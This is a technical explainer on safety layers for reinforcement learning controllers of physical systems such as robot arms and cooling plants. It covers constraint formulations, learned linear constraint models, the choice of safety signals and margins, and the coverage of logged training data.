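# Safe exploration in continuous-action reinforcement learning with learned linear constraint models

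## What a safety layer is and what problem it solves

A safety layer is a calculation that sits between a learning controller and the machine it controls. The controller proposes an action, such as a motor torque or a water temperature, and the layer predicts whether that action would push a measured quantity past its limit. If so, the layer substitutes the nearest action that it predicts to be safe. Engineers want one because a controller that learns by trial and error will eventually try something that damages the machine. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed a layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that learns its predictions from records of past operation, so nobody has to write down the physics.

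### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning program, or agent, works in time steps. At each step it reads the state, a set of numbers that describe the system, and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. A reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

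In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an agent run the chiller plants that cool a university campus and a large commercial building. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and water flow rates, and chose 12 control values. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The agent used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller it replaced at one site and about 13% less at the other.

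The usual mathematical description of this setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward function, the discount factor, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from a given state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.

The agent is not given the transition probabilities, so it has to explore, which means trying actions to learn what they do, including actions that look worse than the best it has found so far. Without exploration, it would stay with the first tolerable policy it found. A bad experiment in a video game only loses the game, but on a chiller plant or a robot arm it can destroy the equipment. The risk is greatest at the start, when the policy is still close to random.

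### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers express safety mathematically by adding costs to the model. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a limit on each. For example, a cost might be 1 at every step on which a temperature is too high and 0 otherwise. The limit can apply to different quantities, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common versions in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Three kinds of requirement matter for safety layers.

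The most common formulation requires the expected total cost to stay at or below a budget d. The expected total cost is the sum of the costs over an episode (one run from start to finish), averaged over many episodes. Wachi and colleagues explain that this formulation is popular because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum and otherwise work much as before. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, still uses it and counts a policy as safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25.

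A state-wise constraint is stricter. It requires a safety signal c(s), a measured quantity such as a temperature, to satisfy c(s) ≤ C at every time step, where C is the limit. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Dropping one glass violates the constraint even if the robot's average over many glasses is good.

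A state-wise chance constraint lies between the two. It requires the safety signal to stay within its limit for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) uses this form for requirements such as collision avoidance, and points out that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected total cost.

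These requirements differ greatly. For example, suppose a cooling unit runs in episodes of 1,000 steps, each step above the temperature limit has a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 25.

- Policy A overheats for 20 steps in every episode. Its expected total cost is 20, so it passes the budget test. It breaks the state-wise constraint in every episode it ever runs, and it fails any chance constraint as well.
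- Policy B runs 99 episodes out of 100 without a fault and overheats for all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. Its expected total cost is 10, which looks twice as good as Policy A. It satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, yet its one bad episode may be the one that destroys the unit.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in general terms in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost has the same problem, because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal.

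Limiting the expected number of violations also limits the probability of at least one violation, but only weakly at the budgets people use. That probability can never exceed the expected number, so a budget of 0.05 violations per episode would guarantee that at most 5% of episodes contain any. A budget of 25 guarantees nothing about the probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. A budget of exactly zero rules out violations, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if they are all zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) build *SB-TRPO* on this fact. They argue that positive budgets suit battery drain or wear and tear, where some is acceptable, but not collisions.

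Wagner and colleagues require only that the finished policy be safe, and they assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting. Zhao and colleagues draw a main distinction in the field between methods that aim for safety once learning has converged and those that aim for it throughout training. Dalal and colleagues pursued the harder goal of satisfying a state-wise constraint from the first training step. They concede that this may be intractable for an arbitrary system, since an action can have consequences many steps later.

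### Why penalties and pruning fall short

A simple way to discourage dangerous actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes one. But the agent lowers its estimate of an action's value only after taking the action and receiving the penalty, and the penalty's effect must then propagate to its estimates for the earlier steps that led there. Dalal and colleagues note that this process requires repeated violations.

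*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) tested four collision penalties on a simulated two-joint arm, which was trained over 15,000 episodes to reach a target without hitting a ball. At a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the ball. Its best strategy was to rush to the target for the bonus, since a collision only started a new episode. At 1,000, it collided less often but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. The arm earned similar rewards at penalties of 100 and 200, but had half as many collisions at 200. The designer therefore has to guess a penalty, the results depend heavily on that guess, and even with a good guess the agent has to collide in order to learn to avoid collisions.

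If a good simulator is available, the collisions can happen there, where they do no damage. The case for this approach is stronger now than it was in 2017, because Mestres and colleagues have trained policies in simulation and run them on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training. But Luo and colleagues found that a detailed physical model of a building takes substantial effort to create, which is hard to justify for an older building that doesn't already have a model.

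Another approach is to remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses. This is straightforward when the action space is discrete, meaning that there is a finite list of actions. If a fan has five speeds, a program can check all five in the current state and rule out the unsafe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call this action masking in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The check can come from data, for instance from a classifier trained on old records to recognise violations.

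A system can't check every action in a continuous action space, because a torque can take any value in a range and a robot sets several torques at once. Luo and colleagues' system instead sampled 100,000 candidate actions at each step and discarded those that a learned model predicted would break a constraint. Spread evenly over 12 dimensions, 100,000 samples cover fewer than three settings per dimension. A plant that acts every five minutes also has far more time for such a search than a robot that acts ten or a hundred times a second.

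Masking can be extended to continuous actions if someone can describe the whole safe region as a shape. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the agent's actions to fit inside a box of safe ones, which works only when the box has the same centre as the full range of actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) generalises the idea to more flexible shapes. Projection doesn't require listing the safe actions or mapping the region they fill. It tests the single action the policy proposes against the constraints and, if that action fails, finds the closest one that passes.

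Projection makes the smallest possible change to the action the policy proposed, but the closest safe action is not necessarily the best for learning. In experiments on a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with masking and with outright replacement of unsafe actions, and replacement performed best on average.

### From hand-written constraints to learned ones

OptLayer, by Pham and colleagues, adds a projection layer to the end of a policy network. At every time step, it solves a quadratic program that minimises the squared distance to the proposed action, subject to a set of linear inequalities. For a six-joint industrial arm, these were 36 limits on joint position, velocity and torque, and 20 collision constraints. The joint limits came automatically from the robot's description file. For the collision constraints, the researchers built a simple convex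 shape around each part of the arm by hand.

In simulation, the arm never collided during 7,000 training episodes, whereas an unconstrained agent learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. The best variant also learned faster, reaching a given average reward in 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 for the unconstrained agent. A variant that learned only from the corrected actions never reached the target, so how the correction enters the training matters greatly. The real arm trained for six hours with a cake as the obstacle and did not touch it.

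All of this requires knowing the constraints. A robot arm's geometry can be read from a file, but Pham and colleagues note that safety constraints are hard to formalise when the system's dynamics are uncertain. Few operators of a cooling plant could write an inequality that relates twelve control settings to the temperature five minutes later, but operators often have years of records.

Dalal and colleagues replaced the hand-written constraints with a model learned from such logged data. Earlier methods for safe learning from records generally needed to know the behaviour policy, the rule that had produced the recorded actions, and moved away from it in small, safe updates. They needed it because an action may have consequences far down the road, so they had to infer long-term behaviour before deployment. In practice the behaviour policy is often unknowable. The records come from human operators,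 or from control software whose logic nobody can easily put into a formula. Dalal and colleagues dropped the requirement by restricting themselves to physical systems whose actions take effect quickly. A record then needs only three parts: a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. (The logs in their own experiments came from random actions in a simulator, so they did not test the method on an operator's real records.)

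A small neural network first learns a linear constraint model for each safety signal from data logged before the agent begins to learn. The model predicts the signal's next value as a linear function of the action, with coefficients that depend on the state. Whenever the policy proposes an action, the safety layer computes the predicted signal and, if it exceeds the limit, moves the action to the nearest one predicted to comply. Because the model is linear, this correction can take a few lines of arithmetic, whereas OptLayer ran an iterative solver. The agent can then learn by any algorithm for continuous control, with the layer active from its first step.

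Correction by projection has since become widely used, according to Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A recent version, *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026), makes the smallest change to a quadrotor's torques that keeps its tilt within limits and satisfies a stability condition. It is fast enough to run in thousands of simulated environments at once.

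The strength of the learned version's safety guarantee is less settled. Dalal and colleagues aimed for zero constraint violations, and their trained agents had none in the simulated tasks. Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless classify the method as giving a probabilistic guarantee, which allows occasional unsafe actions, rather than a hard one. Zhao and colleagues list it as a method for safety during training that assumes linear costs. These descriptions are compatible if the guarantee is understood to depend on three conditions.

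The effect of an action on the safety signal must be close to linear in the action, so that twice the torque has about twice the effect. A valve that does nothing until it is half open violates this assumption. The logged data must also cover the states and the variety of actions for which the model will have to make predictions. If operators always increased the cooling when the temperature rose, the logs contain no data on what happens without that increase. Finally, it must be possible to avert danger within one or a few steps. A vehicle that is already too fast and too close to a wall has no safe action left, so even a perfect one-step model could not prevent the crash. Dalal and colleagues consider this last condition realistic for heat transfer and for objects moved by forces, provided the limit leaves some margin for inertia.

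## Choosing the safety signals, limits and margins

The designer's choice of safety signal partly determines whether a controller can avert danger within one step. For example, a poorly chosen signal can let a moving cart reach a point where no safe action remains, which a better signal would prevent.

### From a requirement to a number

A requirement such as "do not hit the wall" has to be expressed as a number that must stay at or below a limit. If d is the distance to the wall and a robot must keep at least 0.2 metres away, the signal can be c = −d and the limit C = −0.2. Keeping a quantity within a range takes two signals, one for each end. In one of Dalal and colleagues' simulations, a ball had to stay inside a cube, which takes six signals, one for each face.

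The system must measure the signal at every step, because the layer adds a predicted change to the present value. A temperature limit therefore protects only the places that have a sensor. The signal must also vary smoothly, so that a slightly larger action has a slightly larger effect. The force on a robot's foot does not vary smoothly, because it jumps from zero when the foot lands. The action must also change the signal noticeably by the next time step, because the model predicts only one step ahead.

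Many benchmarks supply only a binary cost, which is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise. The model's sensitivity vector holds the coefficients that give the change in the signal per unit of each action component. In nearly all logged data, a binary cost is 0 both before and after the action, so a sensitivity vector of zeros fits almost perfectly. But a model with zero sensitivity predicts that actions have no effect on the signal, so the layer cannot correct them. Dalal and colleagues ended each data-gathering episode at the first violation, so a binary cost would have given them at most one non-zero value per episode. A distance changes in almost every record, even during safe operation.

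In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) tested the 2018 safety layer on eight simulated robot tasks with costs of this kind. In two tasks, the cost was 1 when the robot touched a pillar and 0 otherwise. In the other six, it was max(0, R − d), where R is the radius of a hazardous zone and d is the robot's distance from its centre, so it was zero everywhere outside the zone. In seven of the eight tasks, the cost per episode with the layer was within about 10% of an unprotected agent's. The researchers attribute this mainly to the direct use of a cost that does not ensure that a safe action exists, and also to strongly nonlinear dynamics. The flat costs probably contributed too. In the six zone tasks, using R − d without the max would give a signal that also changes as the robot moves outside the zone.

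The choice of cost also matters for other methods. In their survey of state-wise safety, Zhao and colleagues describe AutoCost, which searches over cost functions represented by a small neural network. Standard algorithms kept violating constraints even with a cost budget of zero, but agents trained with the costs AutoCost found performed well and had no violations.

### One signal or several

A robot among obstacles has a distance to each of them, but Dalal and colleagues' formula for the corrected action assumes that at most one constraint binds at a time. Where two constraints might bind together, they suggest merging them into a single signal, such as the smaller of the distances to two walls. They tried this briefly on their simplest task, a ball on a line between two walls, and got results similar to those with separate signals.

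Merging the obstacle distances into one signal, their minimum, works best when obstacles are far apart, so that one is clearly the nearest. The minimum has a kink where the nearest obstacle changes. For a ball between walls at 0 and 1, moving right increases the minimum up to the midpoint and reduces it after that. The kink is harmless in the middle of a wide corridor, where neither limit is close. But in a corner or a narrow gap, a correction away from one wall can push the robot into the other, so separate signals are safer there.

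The nearest obstacle is also not always the most dangerous, since a robot may be moving away from it and quickly towards another. The implicit safe set algorithm therefore gives each obstacle a score that combines distance with closing speed, and constrains the highest score. Delays can be another reason to keep signals separate. According to *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), a safety filter must treat constraints separately if the action takes a different number of steps to affect each one.

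### A cart that cannot stop in time

Consider a cart on a track that ends at x = 1. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1, and the position x and speed v become:

x' = x + 0.1v + 0.005a

v' = v + 0.1a

With position as the safety signal (the obvious choice) and a limit of 1, a crash can become unavoidable before the cart violates the limit. For example, if the cart is at x = 0.95 and moving at v = 0.6, full braking gives x' = 0.95 + 0.06 − 0.005 = 1.005, and full acceleration gives 1.015. No action is safe, because the whole range of actions changes the next position by only 0.01.

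A layer that checks only the position also allows the actions that lead to such a state. In the table below, the cart starts at x = 0.82 and the policy keeps outputting full acceleration.

| Step | Position | Speed | Next position with full acceleration | Next position with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 | 0.6 | 0.885 (approved) | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.7 | 0.960 (approved) | 0.950 |
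| 2 | 0.960 | 0.8 | 1.045 (rejected) | 1.035 |

At step 0, the cart could still have stopped exactly at the end of the track by braking fully for six steps. The layer first intervenes at step 2, which is too late to stop the cart before the track ends.

Control engineers describe this delay by the signal's relative degree, the number of time steps before an action affects the signal. For continuous motion, they count how many times they must differentiate the signal before the action appears. A position controlled by a force has relative degree 2, because force changes speed and speed changes position. Dalal and colleagues tested a ball whose velocity the agent set directly, which gives relative degree 1, and a simulated spaceship that the agent steered by thruster force, which gives relative degree 2. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) note in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree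 Constraints for Black-Box Systems* that basic physics is enough to find the relative degree, even when the full equations of motion are unknown.

Relative degree counted in time steps can be misleading. It may depend on how a program divides continuous motion into steps, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder*. The cart's position has relative degree 1 here because a appears in the formula for x'. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes a similar car with the simpler formula x' = x + 0.1v, which makes the relative degree 2. The cart is no easier to stop under the first formula, so a designer should check how large the sensitivity is as well as whether it is zero.

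### Adding the braking distance

A cart that brakes with a deceleration of 1 needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. The designer can therefore replace the position with the point where the cart would come to rest under full braking, c = x + v²/2, and keep the limit at 1. Substituting the equations of motion gives the next value:

c' = c + 0.1v + (0.005 + 0.1v)a + 0.005a²

At v = 0.6, the sensitivity of c is 0.065, compared with 0.005 for the position. With full braking, a = −1, the added terms cancel and c' = c. So whenever c is at or below 1, at least one action keeps it there, which makes these states an invariant set. The position never exceeds c, so keeping c at or below 1 also keeps the cart from passing the end of the track. The cart at x = 0.95 that cannot stop in time has c = 1.13, far over the limit. At that speed, keeping c within the limit requires full braking from x = 0.82.

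A linear model leaves out the term 0.005a², so its prediction can be too low by up to 0.005, and the designer has to lower the limit by that amount. The designer should also set the braking distance to zero when the cart is moving away from the limit, or the layer will treat that motion as dangerous.

A simpler signal is c = x + kv, which is exactly linear in the action and equally sensitive to it at every speed. The implicit safe set algorithm uses a signal of this form. In the simplest case, its design rule requires k to be at least the top speed divided by the strongest deceleration, which gives k = 1 for a cart with a top speed of 1. At v = 0.6, the layer must then start slowing the cart at x = 0.4 instead of 0.82, which leaves much of the track unused.

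Bouvier and colleagues use the same idea to stop a pole balanced on a cart from tilting more than 0.2 radians. Between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, the permitted angular speed falls linearly from 1 radian per second to zero, which is the same as requiring the angle plus 0.1 times the angular speed to stay at or below 0.2. In simulation, their policy kept the pole within the limit whenever it entered this zone at a permitted speed, whereas an ordinary policy sometimes failed. Their guarantee doesn't cover a pole that enters the zone faster than permitted, because inertia makes some violations physically impossible to prevent.

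The squared speed has a weakness of its own, since its sensitivity to the action is zero when the cart stands still. This does little harm for the cart, because a single step from rest adds at most 0.01 to the signal. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show a worse case on a small drone. Their filter used a control barrier function, a function of the state whose sign marks the safe set, to keep the drone inside an ellipse of permitted heights and vertical speeds. When the vertical speed was zero, thrust had no immediate effect on this function, so the filter let any thrust through. Near such states the thrust swung rapidly between 14% below hovering thrust and 37% above it, and the drone left the safe set. Replacing the ellipse with five linear constraints stopped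 the swings but excluded a large part of the safe region.

For many machines, nobody can specify a braking distance, so SPICE, the system that Anderson and colleagues built, checks several steps ahead instead. On one benchmark it had 6 violations during training, compared with 2,374 for a standard algorithm that limits expected cost. But on three of the ten benchmarks it had more violations than a rival method that used a neural network to predict long-term safety. The researchers suspect that SPICE's short horizon is one reason. It can't check very far ahead because its linear approximation is accurate only near the current state.

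Another option is to learn the safety signal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces hand-designed constraints with a network that predicts safety over a future time window. Anderson and colleagues object that networks of this general kind need data from several unsafe trajectories, which safe exploration is supposed to avoid.

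### How large a margin

Dalal and colleagues kept distance as the signal and dealt with inertia by tightening the limit. The ball was allowed anywhere between 0 and 1 in each direction, but they set the layer to keep it between 0.1 and 0.9. For the spaceship, they left a gap of 0.05 from each wall in a corridor of width 1. They counted a violation only when the ball or ship reached the outer boundary, so either may have entered the margin even though they reported zero violations.

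A fixed margin on the cart's position is only enough up to a certain speed. If the layer constrains the position to 0.95 and brakes fully from there, the remaining 0.05 is enough to stop the cart from speeds up to about 0.32. A margin of 0.1 covers speeds up to about 0.45, and a top speed of 1 needs a margin of 0.5. That margin also keeps a slow cart out of half the track, although it could stop almost at once. The braking-distance signal avoids this by reserving less space at lower speeds.

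A larger margin gives more protection but leaves the agent less room. The ball experiments could hardly reveal this drawback, because the targets appeared only between 0.2 and 0.8, well inside the tightened limits. In a cooling plant, the cheapest operating point may lie close to the temperature limit, in which case every degree of margin increases energy use. Liu and colleagues add that the size of the margin affects feasibility, meaning whether any permitted action remains.

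Results for the implicit safe set algorithm give some idea of how much reward is lost to strict protection. The algorithm had no violations in any of the eight tasks. When the robot only had to reach a goal, it earned between 90% and 108% of an unprotected agent's reward. When it had to push a box to the goal, it earned 84% with one hazard and 73% with four.

### The backup controller

A margin can still be too small. Dalal and colleagues point out that critical industrial systems often have a cautious, already trusted backup controller that takes over when a signal nears its limit. It hands control back once the system is well away from danger. Because the backup is less efficient than the learning agent, every takeover costs money, and the researchers present their layer partly as a way to make takeovers rarer.

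With a backup in place, the designer can use a smaller margin in the safety layer, because a bad prediction usually causes inefficient operation rather than a crash. But the backup has to take over early enough. For the cart, the backup is full braking, which works from any state where x + v²/2 is at most 1. A trigger based on position alone would fail, just as position failed as a safety signal. The trigger also has to allow for one bad step. At v = 0.6, a step of full acceleration adds 0.13 to the braking-distance signal, so a monitor that reacts only after such a step must take over once the signal passes 0.87.

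The right backup depends on the machine, since a cart can brake but a drone can't safely cut its motors. Brunke and colleagues used hovering thrust, and their filter gave it more weight as the sensitivity approached zero. The swings in thrust shrank to at most 2% of the drone's weight, and the drone stayed inside its safe set. They warn that a backup must return the system to states where the filter works, or the backup will stay in control indefinitely.

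Recovery RL learns its backup, training a recovery policy on logged data along with a network that determines when to use it. Zhao and colleagues object in their survey that this network is not guaranteed to detect an unsafe action. Such a backup also depends on the same logs as the safety layer, so gaps in the data can make both fail in the same situation.

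## Collecting the logged data and judging its coverage

A safety layer can correct an action reliably only if the logs include the effects of other actions in similar conditions. Coverage is how well the logged data represent the states and the range of actions for which the model will have to make predictions. A few hours of deliberately varied operation can give better coverage than years of records from a machine that always ran the same way.

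### What the records have to contain

Because the linear constraint model needs only single-step records, these can come from different operators and different years.

The recorded state must include whatever else affects the safety signal during the step. In a server room, for example, the temperature depends on the server load and on earlier cooling commands that are still taking effect. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) modelled a Google server floor in 30-second steps, using the last five steps of measurements and commands, along with the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. If a log leaves out the server load, the estimated effect of cooling may include some temperature changes that the load caused.

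The actions must also vary independently in every direction at the states the agent will visit. Each component of the action must sometimes change while the others stay fixed, and the state alone must not determine the action. A designer can ignore who or what chose the actions only if they varied enough in these ways.

### Better predictions, worse corrections

Dalal and colleagues generated logs that meet these conditions well. For each of their four simulated tasks, they ran 1,000 episodes, starting each at a random location and choosing a new random action at every decision. An episode ended at a time limit or at the first violation. Their count of zero violations covers only the later training, not this data collection.

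They also tried drawing one random action per episode and holding it fixed. The model then predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse. They call this counter-intuitive and conclude that exploratory data matters more than low prediction error.

The cart from the previous section suggests how this can happen. Its position changes by 0.1v + 0.005a each step, where v is the speed and a is the acceleration. Suppose the cart starts at rest and holds the same acceleration for ten steps, which brings its speed to v = a. In the next step, its position changes by 0.105a. Only 0.005a of this comes from the new action, and the rest from speed the cart already had.

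The 2018 model has no drift term, so it fits the whole change as a sensitivity times the action. On these records, a sensitivity of 0.105 fits perfectly, although the true value is 0.005. A layer that used the fitted value would make corrections 21 times too small.

If the acceleration instead changes randomly at every step, the current action is unrelated to the current speed. The same model predicts less accurately because it can't account for the 0.1v term. But random accelerations average zero, so the speed's effect cancels out over many records and the estimated sensitivity is close to 0.005. In the spaceship tasks, the agent also controls acceleration, through force. In the ball tasks, the recorded state includes the velocity, which soon matches a held action, so the effects of velocity and action could be confused in a similar way.

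### Measuring coverage with the Gram matrix

The Gram matrix measures how much the logged actions varied in each direction. To compute it, take n records from similar states, subtract the average action from each action, and call the results a₁ to aₙ, each written as a column of numbers. The Gram matrix is then:

G = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + … + aₙaₙᵀ

Each diagonal entry is the sum of squares of one action component, and the other entries measure how much two components varied together. Subtracting the average matters because a valve that always stays 70% open has large recorded values but no variation.

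Suppose an engineer estimates the sensitivities by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. If each record has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the covariance matrix of the estimates is σ²G⁻¹. For any unit vector u, uᵀGu is the sum of the squared variations along u. The smallest eigenvalue of G, λ_min, is the minimum of this sum over all directions. The standard error is largest in the direction that attains this minimum, where it equals σ/√λ_min. The confidence sets used in one-step safety proofs are also based on this standard error.

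For example, suppose 100 records have noise of 0.01, and two action components varied independently with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05.

- The entry for the widely varied component is 100 × 0.5² = 25, so the standard error of its sensitivity is 0.01/√25 = 0.002.
- The entry for the barely varied component is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, so the standard error of its sensitivity is 0.01/√0.25 = 0.02.

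If both true sensitivities are 0.03, the range within two standard errors of the true value is 0.026 to 0.034 for the widely varied component and −0.01 to 0.07 for the other. We therefore can't tell from the logs whether the second component raises or lowers the safety signal. Reducing the second component's standard error to 0.002 would take 10,000 records at the same amplitude, or 100 records at ten times the amplitude.

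### When two controls always move together

Many controllers link their outputs by a fixed rule. For example, a cooling controller may open the water valve in proportion to the fan speed, so that the second action component is always k times the first. The Gram matrix then has an eigenvalue of exactly zero in the direction (k, −1), because the logged actions never vary in that direction. The logs can determine only the combined effect g₁ + k·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the sensitivities to the fan and the valve. More records of the same kind will not separate g₁ from g₂.

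For example, let k = 1 and let the true sensitivities of the temperature be −0.1 for the fan and −0.3 for the valve. A model with −0.6 for the fan and +0.2 for the valve fits the logs equally well, because both pairs sum to −0.4. Suppose this model predicts a temperature 0.2 degrees over the limit. The smallest change that removes the predicted excess is to raise the fan by 0.3 and close the valve by 0.1. The model predicts a drop of 0.2 degrees, but the true change is −0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0, so the correction does not lower the temperature.

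A fitting method that penalizes large coefficients would set both to −0.2. The predictions are correct as long as the fan and valve keep moving together, but an exploring agent will move them separately. If it raises the fan by 0.5 and closes the valve by 0.5, the model predicts no change, but the temperature rises by 0.1.

### Why records from a working controller mislead

A similar problem arises when the state determines the action, as in closed-loop systems, where a controller chooses each action from the latest measurements. Most industrial logs come from such systems.

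Suppose that each extra unit of server load warms a room by 1 degree per step, and each extra unit of cooling lowers the temperature by 1 degree. The controller adds 0.8 units of cooling for each extra unit of load, so a logged step with one extra unit of load shows 0.8 extra units of cooling and a temperature rise of 0.2 degrees. Fitting the temperature change to cooling alone gives a sensitivity of 0.2/0.8 = +0.25, when the true value is −1. A safety layer using this model would reduce the cooling in an overheating room.

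Adding the load to the model doesn't make it possible to separate the effects of load and cooling, because the two always move together in these logs. This problem shows up only in a Gram matrix that includes the load as well as the actions, where one eigenvalue is zero. A Gram matrix of the actions alone has no eigenvalue near zero, because the cooling does vary.

Control engineers avoid this with a requirement called persistent excitation. An input is persistently exciting if, in every time window of a fixed length, the smallest eigenvalue of its Gram matrix stays above a fixed positive number. When actions have delayed effects, the matrix covers past actions as well as present ones, so the input must also vary at suitable speeds. For example, switching a heater every minute reveals little about walls that take a day to warm up. A controller that works well tends to settle into a steady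 state, which provides almost no excitation.

### Evidence from cooling and heating systems

Lazic and colleagues compared three sources of training data on the Google server floor, which had dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. They trained one linear model on three hours of exploration, during which every fan and valve followed its own random path within a safe range. They trained a second on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data, and a third on three hours in which a controller always applied the settings that looked best under its current estimates. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day.

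At comparable temperatures and pressures, the average cost of fan power and water was 110 units with the exploration data, 118 with the week of ordinary records and 140 with the controller that never explored. Exploration also gave the lowest cost in each of four combinations of server load and water temperature. The researchers worried that a model trained on the ordinary records could learn to ignore the fan and the valve, because the old controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water and the model could learn that offset instead.

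A cost difference of about 7% over a single day is modest, so the ordinary records were of some use. The test also measured the cost of steady operation, which gives little evidence of how accurate predictions are near a safety limit.

In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) later used simulations of heated buildings to test how models respond to actions. Two common types of controller kept a building within a narrow band of temperatures and heating levels. They trained one network on a year of records under ordinary control and another on a year in which the heating repeatedly ramped up and down, then tested a range of heating levels from a range of starting temperatures. The network trained on ordinary records predicted the correct direction of the temperature change in 76% of cases, compared with 96% for the one trained on ramps. A network trained on many ordinarily controlled buildings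 was correct in only 54%, so adding buildings did not make up for the lack of varied actions. The test covered one building at one moment in winter.

In a larger comparison, *Very Exciting* (Raisch, Koch and colleagues, 2026) trained three standard types of neural network on records from 64 simulated buildings and used them to control 32 others for a month. The control cost in the table is the sum of a discomfort score and a heating score, and the errors are in kelvin.

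| Training records | Network | Error on ordinary records | Error during control | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | Multilayer perceptron | 0.07 | 3.56 | 81,198 |
| Ordinary operation | LSTM | 0.08 | 1.14 | 4,597 |
| Ordinary operation | Transformer | 0.03 | 1.31 | 15,703 |
| Ramps | Multilayer perceptron | 0.27 | 0.26 | 607 |
| Ramps | LSTM | 0.24 | 0.25 | 610 |
| Ramps | Transformer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 637 |

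The networks trained on ordinary records were the best at predicting other ordinary records but by far the worst when used to choose actions. An engineer who picked a model by its error on held-out logs would have picked one of them. These results quantify a pattern that Dalal and colleagues reported in 2018. The pattern may be easy to miss in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a system actually saves.

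A longer log of the same kind doesn't help much either. Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, gave general-purpose forecasting models between one and 21 days of records from simulated heat pumps. A longer history of ordinary records reduced the forecast error but did not improve the predicted response to a change in control. When the control had been deliberately varied, the predicted response improved with both the length of the record and the amplitude of the variation, and a sufficient amplitude was essential. A linear model fitted to 21 days of ordinary records recovered a significant part of the response, whereas the forecasting model Chronos-2 showed none. That is mildly encouraging for a safety layer, which is also linear in the action, although its coefficients come from a neural network.

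The strongest case for using ordinary logs comes from a working data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely on historical records. They describe the records' coverage as narrow, because conventional controllers had produced them. In one two-day test period, several fans under the old controllers ran at almost constant speed for long stretches. The new controller still cut cooling energy by 14–21% and had no safety violations in 2,000 hours.

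However, Zhan and colleagues penalised actions that strayed from the logged ones and built knowledge of the room's layout and physics into their model. They started by controlling four cooling units and added the rest in stages. An agent that explores with a safety layer has no such penalty, so the layer has to check whatever the agent proposes, including combinations that no controller has tried.

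### Few records near the limit

Coverage is usually worst near the limit, where the safety layer intervenes, because operators avoid that region and a backup controller takes over when the system gets close. The few records from there may therefore contain only one kind of action, such as full cooling. A Gram matrix computed over the whole log can be well conditioned even when the matrix for this region has an eigenvalue near zero.

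A shortage of violations is less serious when the safety signal is continuous. A motor affects the distance to a wall in much the same way just inside the limit as just outside it, so a model can learn this sensitivity from safe records alone. This fails if the physics changes at the limit, for example if a relief valve opens there.

Logs that contain only safe states also don't show from which of those states a violation can no longer be avoided. If someone stops a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle, the log ends in a state that satisfies the constraint but would have led to a collision. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that existing methods for learning safe policies from logs fail on such data because they treat all the recorded states as equally safe.

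Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations in simulation. It fits a model of the system's dynamics to the safe records and uses a large language model to turn a written description of the constraint into a deliberately cautious cost function. This function is checked against up to 100 real unsafe records to see whether it identifies them all as unsafe. PROCO then simulates short runs from logged states, keeps those that end in a violation, and uses them to learn which earlier states are infeasible.

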